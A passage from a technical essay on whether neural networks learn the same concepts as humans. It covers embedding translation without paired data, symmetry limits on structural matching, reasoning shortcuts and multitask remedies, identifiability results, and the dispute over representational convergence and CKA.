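| 100 | about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 0.96 |
| 300 | about 3 × 10⁶¹⁴ | 0.98 |

Adding a third system helped too, mainly when there were few concepts. Roads and Love used a measure of alignment strength that is 1 if no wrong mapping outscores the right one and 0 if they all do. Adding audio to text and images raised alignment strength from 0.50 to 0.61 with ten concepts, but only from 0.945 to 0.954 with 59. Systems made up of the words children learn earliest were also easier to align than systems of random words. Bad mistakes lowered the score more than mild ones did. For example, confusing a pear with a violin lowered it about eight times as much as confusing a pear with an apple.

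These results show that the right mapping tends to score well, but not that anyone could find it. The middle column of the table grows much faster than the last one improves, and Roads and Love left the search for later work. People had also labelled the photographs and clips, so the systems started with human categories. Roads and Love partly addressed this by repeating the test with a network that had learned from unlabelled pixels, and still found fairly strong alignment.

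### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Later researchers did carry out the search, on a much larger scale. An embedding model turns a passage of text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two models' embeddings of the same passage usually look unrelated. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a system that learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without seeing both models' embeddings of any one passage.

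Vec2vec was trained on a million embeddings from each model, with no passage shared between the two sets. One part translates embeddings into the other model's space. Another learns to distinguish these translations from real embeddings, and the translator is trained to make them harder to distinguish. That alone could produce realistic embeddings of the wrong passages, so training also penalises the translator if translating an embedding there and back changes it, or if two translations are more or less similar to each other than their originals were.

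To test a translation, the researchers looked for the closest of 8,192 real embeddings in the target space. Between five text models, the closest embedding came from the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, depending on the models and the direction. For one pair of models, removing the penalty for changed similarities cut the success rate from 91% to zero. Removing the penalty for embeddings that changed when translated there and back also cut it to zero. Preserving relations was therefore essential in this system, but not enough by itself.

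Success rates varied much more in other tests. On medical records, which were unlike the training passages, they ranged from 1% to 100%. With CLIP, which was also trained on images, they ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

A simpler method, closer to ABSURDIST, did better on the text models. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, sorted each model's embeddings into about twenty clusters, matched clusters across models by their similarities to the other clusters in their own model, and used the matches to rotate one space onto the other. Dar repeated the clustering thirty times to average out bad matches and then refined the rotation. The method found the right passage at least 96% of the time for every pair of models, using 60,000 passages instead of two million. So for these models the two spaces differ by little more than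 a rotation.

### Pictures and words

Those models all learned from text, so their agreement may partly reflect similar training. Matching a vision model with a language model is a harder test. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) averaged each model's representations of ten categories, such as cats and airplanes, and looked for the mapping between the models that best preserved the distances between categories. With the best vision models, accuracy reached 80% on one set of images and 100% on another, compared with 10% for guessing.

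A mapping can beat random mappings and still be mostly wrong. In a case where the best-scoring mapping was entirely correct, three quicker search methods found mappings that distorted the distances roughly 1.7 to 4 times as much and got only 19% to 38% of the categories right. Accuracy also fell as the number of categories grew, even though Schnaus and colleagues had used the true pairing to pick categories on which the two models agreed. Adding concepts gives each concept more relations, but it also adds close neighbours that the two systems may arrange differently. Whether matching gets easier depends on which effect is larger, which could explain the apparent conflict with Roads and Love.

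*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, dropped the averaging and matched individual images with individual captions. Its new method, GeoWarP, ranked on average about 15% of the candidates ahead of the true match. Random matching would give 50%, and vec2vec did little better than that. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, gives 0.06%. GeoWarP usually misses the right caption but finds roughly the right region of meaning, and its mapping chose the right one of ten categories for a picture 47% of the time.

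Kordes and Dorent (2026), in *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport*, point to a likely reason. Image and text models tend to place the same things close together, but at different distances from each other. Their method starts from 100 to 500 known pairs and describes every other image or caption by its similarity to those. Goldstone and Rogosky helped ABSURDIST in the same way with a single pair, and GeoWarP also improves when given a few.

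### Why even spacing defeats the method

No amount of searching helps if several mappings fit equally well. For example, if nine equally bright and vivid hues are spaced evenly around a colour circle, moving every hue one step round leaves all the distances between them the same. Counting reflections, eighteen mappings of the hues onto themselves fit perfectly, but only one matches each hue with itself. Like the three siblings, the hues have automorphisms, and a method that uses only distances can't choose between them. Roads and Love mention the extreme case, in which every concept is equally similar to every other, so any mapping fits as well as any other.

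Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, gave a matching program 64 times as many attempts at the nine-hue circle, and its average error hardly changed. Adding hues around the same circle, up to 72, didn't help either, but varying how bright and vivid the colours were did, because it gave the hues different distances to one another. With nine irregularly chosen colours, the program succeeded even with the fewest attempts.

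Matching can fail just as badly when the relations are only nearly symmetrical. Xu and Kanan showed nine evenly spaced hues to 12 vision models and took 93 internal representations from them, none perfectly symmetrical. They split the units of each representation into two halves and tried to match the colours across the halves. In 75% of cases, at least half the colours were matched to something quite different, a result they call catastrophic. When they chose nine other colours to avoid symmetry, the figure fell to 2%.

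People's own judgments of the nine hues were uneven enough for the program to match them, given enough attempts. Xu and Kanan also found no sign of exact symmetry in a set of 200 everyday objects, so exact symmetry may not be a problem for ordinary concepts. But random colours were far from symmetrical too, and matching them still failed catastrophically in 15% of cases.

### Does a best mapping amount to shared meaning?

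These methods break the circle in Fodor's dilemma. ABSURDIST can pair Joan's and John's concepts of a mushroom without any information about which beliefs they share, so we can compare roles without first comparing contents. Fodor could still ask whether the distances in the two tables measure the same relation. This is fairly easy to answer for neural networks, because we can calculate the distance between two patterns of activity without interpreting either of them. It is harder to answer for people if the distances come from their ratings, because Joan and John would have to understand "How similar are these?" in the same way.

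Goldstone and Rogosky propose to replace shared concepts with corresponding ones. John's concept of an alligator may be similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond, because John's concept of a crocodile matches hers better. Correspondence lets us say that John, who thinks mushrooms grow from seeds, knows less about mushrooms than Joan does. It also lets us follow one person's concept through a change of belief, which is much of what holism seemed to rule out.

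But there is always a best mapping between two systems of the same size, even if one consists of ten animals and the other of ten cities. So being each other's best match isn't enough for two concepts to share a meaning. The fit must also be good, and the algorithms don't determine how good. ABSURDIST's designers, for example, chose its threshold of 0.55.

The experiments also relied on something other than relations to decide which mapping was right. They checked whether a point was the copy of another point, whether two embeddings came from the same passage, or whether a photograph showed the thing that a word names. A good fit is therefore evidence that two concepts have the same content, but it isn't what makes their content the same. For example, the concepts of water on Earth and Twin Earth would match perfectly, though they are about different liquids. Goldstone and Rogosky accept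 that finding two equivalent concepts doesn't tell us what either of them means.

They also quote a bolder claim by the computer scientists Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that if someone renamed every term in an enormous database of common knowledge G001, G002 and so on, we could work out the original names. They may be right, but they say we would do it "using our knowledge of the world". That would mean matching the database with our own concepts, which are already about something.

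Even a correct pairing can match concepts that apply to different things. In the car with merged switches, the "red light" switch comes on for both red lights and pedestrians. If no other switch responds to red lights, a matching method could reasonably pair this one with the human concept *red light*. The engineers would then know which switch to test, but to discover the mistake they would still have to show the car a pedestrian on a road with no red light.

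## How many wrong concepts does each added task rule out?

If engineers find that their car's "red light" switch also responds to pedestrians, they could add a training task that the faulty switch gets wrong. It would help to know beforehand which tasks would expose the fault and how many other wrong concepts would still pass. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues gave a formula for counting the wrong concepts that pass.

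### Counting the solutions that pass

One of their examples uses three bits, which we can picture as three lamps, each on or off. As in the car example, a neural network sets one switch for each lamp, a fixed rule turns the switch settings into a label, and training supplies only the correct labels. Here the label is the parity of the lamps, which is 1 if an odd number are on and 0 otherwise.

Assume that the input always shows clearly which lamps are on, and that the rule gives exactly one label for each combination of lamps. We can then describe what a network has learned as a map α, which takes each actual combination g to the combination α(g) on the switches. If β is the rule, the network gets every label right when

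β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The engineers want the map that leaves every combination unchanged, α(g) = g. Any other map that meets the condition is a reasoning shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the number of maps that meet the condition.

The number of perfect solutions is easy to work out if the network is flexible enough to learn any map and the training data cover every combination. First, we group the combinations by label. The network can send each combination to any member of its own group, so a group of m combinations allows mᵐ choices, and we multiply these numbers across groups. Under the car's stop rule, one combination of red light and pedestrian means "go" and three mean "stop", so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 perfect solutions, including the intended, merged and swapped switches.

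Four combinations of the lamps have odd parity and four have even parity. That gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 perfect solutions, of which 65,535 are wrong. One wrong solution turns on only the first switch when the parity is odd and no switches when it is even, so a network with this solution has learned only the parity of the lamps.

The count includes only solutions that assign a single combination to each input. A network that outputs probabilities can also divide its probability among several combinations, for instance equally between two with the right parity. If two perfect solutions exist, there are infinitely many mixtures of them. For the most common methods, however, removing all the single-combination shortcuts also removes the mixtures.

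### Which added tasks help

Suppose the engineers add a second task, reporting whether the first lamp is on. Marconato and colleagues proved that training on several tasks together has the same perfect solutions as training on a single task whose rule joins all the others with "and", so a solution must now meet the conditions for both tasks. The two labels together sort the eight combinations into four groups of two, which leaves (2²)⁴ = 256 solutions. If the engineers add a task for the second lamp, every combination gets its own group and only the intended solution is left. They don't need a task for the third lamp, because the parity and the other two lamps determine whether it is on.

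| Tasks | Groups of combinations | Perfect solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | two groups of four | 65,536 |
| Parity and its opposite | two groups of four | 65,536 |
| Parity and first lamp | four groups of two | 256 |
| Parity, first lamp and second lamp | eight groups of one | 1 |

Adding a task that reports the opposite of parity rules out no wrong concepts, since any network that gets the parity right gets its opposite right too. Yet the opposite-parity task and the first-lamp task each have 65,536 solutions on their own, so we can't tell how useful a task will be by looking at it in isolation. An added task helps only if it gives different labels to combinations that the existing tasks don't distinguish.

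If exchanging some concepts leaves the answer to every task unchanged, adding more such tasks won't rule out the exchange. For example, exchanging the first two lamps doesn't change the parity, whether at least two lamps are on, whether all three are in the same state, or how many are on. A network that has its first two switches the wrong way round will therefore do all these tasks perfectly. Similarly, no relation could distinguish the three siblings unless it applied differently to one of them.

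Once a network has learned to report how many lamps are on, adding other tasks that treat the lamps alike rules out no more solutions, because their answers follow from that number. Grouped by how many lamps are on, the combinations form sets of one, three, three and one, so 3³ × 3³ = 729 solutions remain even after a thousand such tasks are added. A task that asks about the first lamp does rule out more solutions, because it treats that lamp differently from the others.

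All these figures assume that training covers every combination. If the three lamps are never on together in training, the tasks don't constrain how an unrestricted network maps that combination. Even the set of tasks that left one solution would then leave eight, all correct on the training data.

### Adding and multiplying digits

Marconato and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits to test the effect of adding a second task. Each input showed two digits, and the concepts were the digits. The only pairs used were 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. Some networks had to output the sum, some the product, and some both.

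Sums alone allow two solutions that get every sum right: the intended reading, and one that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. The second still gives the correct sums of 1, 2 and 4, although it gets every digit wrong.

The researchers compared three methods. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply the right label, and trains the network to raise the total. The Semantic Loss uses the rule only during training. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth, so that gradient descent can work with the rule. These are the concept scores, measured by F1 and averaged over ten runs:

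| Method | Sums only | Products only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.0 | 37.6 | 99.8 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.0 | 76.1 | 99.8 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.0 | 78.1 | 98.3 |

With sums only, the Semantic Loss scored 99.5 on the labels, so nobody could have told from its answers that its concepts were all wrong. The products-only results also fit the theory well. In these data, 2 appears only next to 0, so the product is 0 whatever digit the network takes the 2 to be. The Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read a 2 correctly, although their overall digit scores were fairly high.

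Training on both tasks rules out the wrong reading that sums alone allow, because that reading turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1, which gives 1 instead of 0. This is strong evidence that a second task can repair concepts, but the researchers had picked a task that, according to the count, would work.

It is easy to pick badly. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues consider a network that sees only a 4 followed by a 5 and a 3 followed by a 2. They claim that only the intended reading gives the right sums and products. But addition and multiplication both ignore order, so a network could read the 4 as a 5 and the 5 as a 4 and still get 9 and 20. It could swap the 3 and the 2 as well. If the network reads each digit separately and can take it for anything from 0 to 9, the counts are as follows:

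| Tasks | Perfect ways of reading the four digits |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

The comparison task rules out fewer readings than the product task, but it depends on order, so it rules out exactly the swaps that the product task allows. The 2023 experiment didn't need a comparison task because 0 and 1 each appeared in two different pairs, and swapping them in one pair would have made the other pair wrong.

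According to the overview, Takemura and colleagues (2026) proved that a set of tasks can be free of shortcuts only if no swap of two concept values turns one perfect solution into another. They also showed that a set can meet this requirement and still have shortcuts. The sum and the comparison together are such a set. No swap turns one of their fifteen readings into another, but fourteen of the readings are wrong.

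### When training misses the only solution

The count describes perfect solutions, and training may not find one. Marconato and colleagues ran another test with 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, pairing even digits only with even ones and odd digits only with odd ones. They gave the networks concept labels for only 4 and 9. In principle, these labels and the sums were enough to identify every digit. The pair 4 and 6 adds up to 10, so the label for 4 determines 6, and 6 then determines 0, because 0 and 6 add up to 6. The other even digits follow in the same way, and the odd digits follow from 9.

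Even so, the concept scores were 0.1 for DeepProbLog, 21.5 for the Semantic Loss and 0.2 for Logic Tensor Networks. Adding a penalty that encouraged the networks to use all ten digits equally often raised the scores to 88.0, 41.5 and 98.6. The penalty doesn't favour the right reading over a reshuffled one, so it probably helped by steering training away from solutions with only a few digits. Therefore, even when the constraints are rich enough to determine the concepts, most of the trained networks can still get them wrong.

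How easily a network learns each concept also depends on how often different examples appear. The overview also describes work by Tsamoura and colleagues on a task in which the network outputs the larger of two digits. If all ten answers are equally common, 0 is the easiest digit to learn, because the answer is 0 only when both digits are 0. If the digits themselves are equally common instead, the answer is 9 in 19% of cases and 0 in only 1%, so 9 becomes easier to learn than 0. The task and the possible inputs are the same in both cases.

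### Restricting what the network can learn

Engineers can rule out most of the wrong maps without adding tasks, by building a network that can't learn them. If the same small network processes each lamp separately, it can only copy the lamp, reverse it, always answer "on" or always answer "off". Reversing three lamps changes the parity, and the constant answers also fail, so a single task is enough to determine the concept. This doesn't work with two lamps, because reversing both leaves the parity unchanged.

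Marconato and colleagues confirmed this with three bits. For each of three methods, they trained networks until 30 of them predicted the labels almost perfectly. All the unrestricted networks had learned shortcuts, and none of the restricted ones had. When the task was to add two digits and the data included all 100 pairs, between 83% and 100% of the unrestricted networks had learned shortcuts, and the restriction reduced this to zero.

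Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that this works more generally. Their theorem, as the overview presents it, covers inputs made of k separate items, all read by the same network. It requires that inputs made of one repeated item get a different label for each item, as 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 do. The share of wrong concepts is then at most proportional to the kth root of the share of wrong labels, once that share is small. For sums of two digits, halving the guaranteed limit on concept errors requires cutting label errors to a quarter. The guarantee gets weaker as the number of items grows, and it doesn't apply where the items in a scene are hard to separate. The restriction also failed in the test with even and odd digits, where the networks read each digit separately but saw only some of the pairs.

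### The cost of the remedies

Without a restriction of this kind, predicting the labels better does not protect against wrong concepts. Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that if some label in the training data fits more than one combination of concepts, an unrestricted network can predict the labels perfectly while the penalty for its wrong concepts is as large as we like. The penalty is the usual one in machine learning, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right combination. For example, a network that has learned the parity of three lamps could give the right combination a probability of one in a billion and divide the rest among the three others with the same parity. Its labels would be perfect, and lowering that probability would increase the penalty further.

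Engineers can also tell the network about the concepts directly. In the lamp example, labelling the lamps in one odd and one even combination reduces the 65,536 solutions to 4³ × 4³ = 4,096. Alternatively, engineers can require the network to rebuild its input from the switches, so that no two combinations share a setting. This leaves 4! × 4! = 576 solutions, including those that merely swap two lamps. Rebuilding the input is practical for simple digits but very hard for street scenes.

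In the worst case, excluding all shortcuts requires labels for every combination of concepts. The driving data have 21 concepts, which would make about two million combinations if all of them could occur. Marconato and colleagues' formula for estimating how many perfect solutions the driving rules allow gives a number with more than 900 digits. With so many possible solutions, it is unsurprising that the concept score on these data was so much lower without concept labels. For some actions, the network gave the same concept combination whatever was on the road.

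The overview, which Marconato and colleagues revised in August 2026, compares ten remedies. Researchers had tried four of them, including concept labels, on the driving data, and none removed all the shortcuts. The overview reports results for multitask learning only from digit arithmetic, where the method works very well. But nobody has a general recipe for designing the extra tasks. One could generate candidate tasks and count the shortcuts each would remove, but this is slow and requires knowing the true concepts, which engineers usually don't know.

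Another option is to let the network learn any concepts and rename them afterwards. This can repair a network that reads every 4 as an 8 and every 8 as a 4. But if a network reads both as 6, renaming can't recover the difference. The car's swapped switches are therefore a much smaller problem than its merged ones, provided someone checks for the swap.

### When the network also learns the rules

The count assumes that people have written the rules and that the rules are correct. Most neural networks, including language models, learn both their concepts and how to use them, so errors have more ways to cancel out. In an example from the overview, a network learns to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd, using training data that never put an even digit before an odd one. The network could represent odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, and learn to subtract the second digit's representation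 from the first's. This would give the right answer of 0 or 1 for every training pair, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

Marconato and colleagues call this a joint reasoning shortcut. Such shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary reasoning shortcuts. Extra tasks and concept labels reduce them but can't remove them all, because a network may have the right concepts and still combine them by the wrong rule. Labelling the digits determines when the network applies each concept, but not what it infers from that concept.

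Varied pretraining may prevent some of these errors in language models, but Marconato and colleagues report that Stein and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem there. Language models prompted to invent concepts and write programs using them to solve a task often wrote accurate programs, even though their symbols didn't correspond properly to anything in the input. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but it doesn't arise from a fixed rule, so the formula doesn't apply. No one has yet counted how many wrong concepts a language model's training fails to rule out.

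### Quantities instead of switches

Many concepts are matters of degree, and these have infinitely many solutions, so we can't count them. Researchers instead ask how the learned quantities must relate to the true ones. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that predict several numbers from one shared set of features.

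Suppose objects differ in size and brightness, and that each task is to predict some weighted sum of the two. A network computes a list of features h(x) for each input x, and each task applies its own weights to them. If we put the weights for all the tasks into a matrix W, the predictions are W h(x). Now suppose a second network has features h′ and weights W′ but makes the same predictions, so that

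W h(x) = W′ h′(x) for every input x.

If there are as many independent tasks as features, W is invertible, so h(x) = W⁻¹W′ h′(x). Each network's features are weighted sums of the other's. If one network's features are the true sizes and brightnesses, the other has recovered them up to an invertible linear map.

This holds only if no task is a weighted sum of the others. For example, predicting size plus brightness and predicting twice that sum count as one task. The theorem also assumes that different objects never produce the same input, that the targets are weighted sums of the underlying factors plus noise, and that the factors vary enough to span the whole space. The network must have exactly as many features as there are factors, and training must reach the best possible fit.

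Knowing the features up to a linear map still leaves many possibilities. One feature might be size plus brightness and the other size minus brightness. Together they contain all the information, since adding them gives twice the size, but neither feature is size. More tasks of the same kind won't help, because the task weights can undo any such mixing. This is a symmetry like exchanging two lamps, but with infinitely many versions.

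To remove the mixing, we need assumptions about the factors. In *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*, Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) assumed that the factors are statistically independent of one another and don't follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). They also required the network's features to be independent of one another. If there are as many independent tasks as factors, and the factors can be recovered exactly from the inputs, the features must equal the true factors, except that their order and scale may differ.

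The bell curve is an exception because of its symmetry. If size and brightness are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, their sum and difference are independent too, so requiring independence doesn't favour either description. With other distributions, mixing the factors generally makes the features depend on one another. Ahuja and colleagues trained an ordinary network and then separated its features with independent component analysis, a standard method for unmixing signals. This could recover the factors even with fewer tasks than factors.

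Chen and colleagues reached the same result, up to order and scale, by using differences between the tasks. They assumed that some factors cause the target while others are effects of it, and that this division varies from task to task. Their method did better than more general ones on artificial data and real molecular data. They note that earlier work, which relied on each task using only a few features, needed more than 100,000 tasks in its experiments.

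These theorems are the best support for the idea that more tasks fix more meaning, but they assume that concepts vary independently and that every task depends on a simple weighted sum of them. Size and brightness might vary independently, but injury, pain and anger tend to occur together. The weighted-sum assumption is also hard to believe for every task involving them.

The order and scale of the features are harmless if engineers train new weights for each new task. But if they attach a rule written in advance, as they did in the ambulance, they need to know which feature is which.

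### What success at many goals requires

Agents that pursue goals can have shortcuts too. The overview describes an environment from Umili and colleagues (2024) in which an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. Either object can come first, so the agent can mistake each for the other without losing any reward. The mistake matters only if someone later asks for the gem alone. Also training the agent to reach only the gem would have prevented the mistake, which suggests that an agent able to achieve many goals must have got a lot right about its environment.

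Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that keeps performing well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved a theorem about agents that pursue goals. The theorem covers an agent that can see the full state of its environment, where the next state depends only on the current state, the agent's action and possibly chance. If the agent comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, then its policy (how it chooses actions given a goal) contains all the information needed to simulate the environment.

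In the proof, we get this information by giving the agent goals and observing what it does. Imagine a button that sometimes turns on a light. We let an agent choose between two goals for its next hundred presses, either that the light comes on at most sixty times or that it comes on more than sixty times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. By repeating this with other thresholds, we can find where its choice changes and so estimate how often the button works. Longer sequences of presses give finer estimates.

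*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. It also shows that the theorem holds for less general agents, because the proof requires only goals made of two subgoals, like the pair of options about the light.

This is a kind of determination, because the agent's success rules out inaccurate models of what its actions lead to, and more demanding goals allow less error. But the theorem for fully visible environments assumes the agent already knows the state it is in, such as whether the light is on. The car's concepts went wrong when it had to learn to tell a red light from a pedestrian in a picture.

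The theorems also don't determine how the agent represents what it knows. The proof uses only the agent's choices, so two agents that always choose alike yield the same model, even if one plans with recognisable concepts of buttons and lights and the other looks up its actions in an enormous table. A model can also leave things out because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, it needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

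Concepts like harm raise a further difficulty because they classify outcomes as well as helping to predict them. Two agents could agree exactly on what would happen if someone mixed two chemicals, including who would breathe the fumes and what the fumes would do to them, and still disagree about whether that counted as harm. Goals defined only by physical states would never reveal the difference. Ruling out the wrong concept would require a training task whose right answer depends on what people count as harm.

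## Do networks trained on more tasks converge, and on human concepts?

We can't predict which solutions networks will learn just by counting the solutions that fit their tasks. To find out, researchers can train many networks and compare their internal representations. If each added task rules out some solutions, networks trained on many tasks should have more similar representations than networks trained on few.

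Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. On their view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of one world, and networks trained on either would gradually recover that world.

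"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks to converge. The first is the multitask scaling hypothesis, that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. The second is that larger networks should be better at finding the best representation. The third is that a general bias towards simple solutions should keep large networks from finding needlessly different ones.

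The multitask hypothesis needs two qualifications. Adding a task may not rule out any solutions, just as the opposite-parity task ruled out none for the three lamps. Even when it does rule some out, the remaining solutions can still be very different, so whether networks converge also depends on which ones training tends to produce.

### Comparing two networks

The units of two networks don't line up, so researchers compare relations between examples, as Laakso and Cottrell did with colours. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for this purpose. Researchers show both networks the same examples and record each network's activity as a list of numbers per example. They shift the lists so that they average zero, then fill in a table K of how similar the first network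 makes each pair of examples. To get the similarity of a pair, they multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. The second network gets its own table, L. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs of examples. The score is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale, and rotating or enlarging either network's space doesn't change it.

Suppose one network represents a red light as −1, a pedestrian as 0 and an empty road as 1. Another network, like the car with merged switches, represents them as −1, −1 and 2. Their CKA is 9/12, or 0.75, although the second network represents a pedestrian and a red light with the same value.

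Huh and colleagues mainly used a different measure. They listed each example's nearest neighbours in two networks and calculated the share that appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision models, the ones that did well on more tests were more alike by this measure. Language models that predicted text better also represented captions more like the way vision models represented the corresponding pictures.

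However, the highest similarity between language and vision models was only 0.16. With ten nearest neighbours per example, the two models shared between one and two of them on average. That is far above the chance level of about 0.01 for 1,024 examples, but Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 was noise or a real difference.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect pictures and text to lead to the same representation. Imagine a world in which each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and different events never produce the same ones. A network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Given enough data and a smooth enough world, its best representation f satisfies

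f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant.

The left side is the similarity of observations a and b. The fraction on the right is how much more often they occur together than by chance. Since each picture corresponds to one sentence, this fraction is the same for two pictures as for the two matching sentences. A network trained on pictures would therefore learn the same similarities as one trained on sentences.

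Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the similarity between language and vision models, as their argument implies.

None of this isolates the effect of tasks, because more capable models also tend to be larger and to have learned from more data.

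### Seven tasks about one map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, varied the tasks while keeping the world and the type of network the same. The world was a flat map of 5,075 real cities. Small networks of the kind used for language models learned from lines of text such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. Each city's number was random, and the networks were never given coordinates.

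In five of the seven tasks, the networks had to give the distance between two cities, the area of a triangle of cities, the angle formed by three cities, the compass direction from one city to another, or the perimeter of a shape with cities at its corners. In the other two, they had to determine whether a city lay inside a region marked out by other cities, or whether the lines joining two pairs of cities crossed.

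Park's networks learned each task on its own except the crossing task, which they learned only when Park combined it with another. In the successful networks, Park could recover the cities' coordinates with a probe, a simple formula fitted to read a property from a network's internal activity. But networks trained on the distance task arranged the cities in thin threads, those trained on the angle task in a sheet, and those trained on the compass task in separate clusters. CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48, and networks trained on the same task from different random starting numbers could also differ considerably.

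When networks were trained on two tasks each, the average CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of task combinations. Networks became more alike even when they had no task in common, for example when one learned distance and area and another learned angle and compass direction. In most of the layers Park measured, average CKA for networks without shared tasks levelled off at about 0.85 with two or three tasks.

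This is good evidence that adding tasks can cause convergence. The networks that failed to learn the crossing task had almost no similarity to the others, so using the same type of network and the same city names wasn't enough to produce a high CKA. But part of the effect might come from seeing more varied examples. Park gave every network the same amount of training but used a million different examples per task, so networks with two tasks saw twice as many different examples as networks with one.

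The added tasks changed how the networks encoded the map. They can't have worked by ruling out wrong maps, because the distances between all the cities already fix the map, apart from its position and orientation, and the distance-trained networks did contain the coordinates. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that networks converge when their tasks together span the space underlying the data. In Park's experiment, the distance task depended on both of a city's coordinates yet gave the most unusual representation, so involving every dimension of the map wasn't enough for convergence.

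### Adding a hundred cities

Park then trained one network on all seven tasks, and its internal arrangement of the cities looked like a world map even without a probe. Next, Park tested whether this network could learn about Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Park fine-tuned the network, which means training it further, on 100,000 examples of one task involving the new cities, along with some of the old data so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned.

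If the network used one map for everything, learning a new city's location through one task should have let it answer questions about that city in all the others. This largely happened when the new examples were about angles. When they were about distances, the network could answer only distance questions about the new cities, even though their distances to other cities determined the answers to nearly all the other questions.

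Fine-tuning on two tasks should work at least as well as fine-tuning on the better one alone, but it usually worked worse when one of the two was distance. Park trained a probe on the old cities and used it to locate the new ones, and its errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair included distance. A network that had the invented cities in its data from the beginning placed them as accurately as any others, so the location of Atlantis wasn't the problem. The same problem occurred in networks with about four times as many adjustable numbers.

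Park calls tasks like this "divergent", meaning that a network trained on one of them alone ends up unlike networks trained on other tasks. Only the distance task is divergent here, so we don't know how common such tasks are. Park also doesn't claim to have found the mechanism, and the networks were tiny. But the result shows that a network can use a shared representation for the concepts it has already learned and still fail to connect a new concept to it. The new cities had only part of the inferential role of the old ones, even though the network could perform all seven tasks.

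### Fractured representations

One explanation Park considers is that the shared map is less unified than it looks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue that a network can perform well even when its internal representation is disorganised. They call a representation fractured if it handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, for example when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

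Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Researchers can also display each hidden unit's output as a picture to see what the unit contributes. One network, evolved through an open-ended process of artificial evolution called Picbreeder, drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to train another network to draw exactly the same skull. The evolved network built the skull from largely separate, reusable parts, but the trained one used a jumble of fragments.

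These two networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their behaviour could distinguish them. They are like Block's machines that add by different methods. Their internal difference matters when someone alters them, because changes to the evolved network tend to vary a meaningful feature of the picture, while changes to the other tend to spoil the picture.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have the same problem. Each network they trained had one fixed goal, which is when they most expect fracture, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on many tasks would prevent it. Park's seven-task network suggests that such training may not prevent it completely.

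### The 2026 dispute about larger models

Researchers began to dispute in 2026 whether large models really converge, largely because of how they measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

One cause of inflated similarity scores is the length of the lists of numbers that represent each example. Even unrelated lists have some similarity by chance, which raises the CKA score. For purely random lists, the expected score is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the length of each list and n is the number of examples. The score is about 0.5 if d equals n, and about 0.9 if d is eight times n. Another cause is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances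 to score high.

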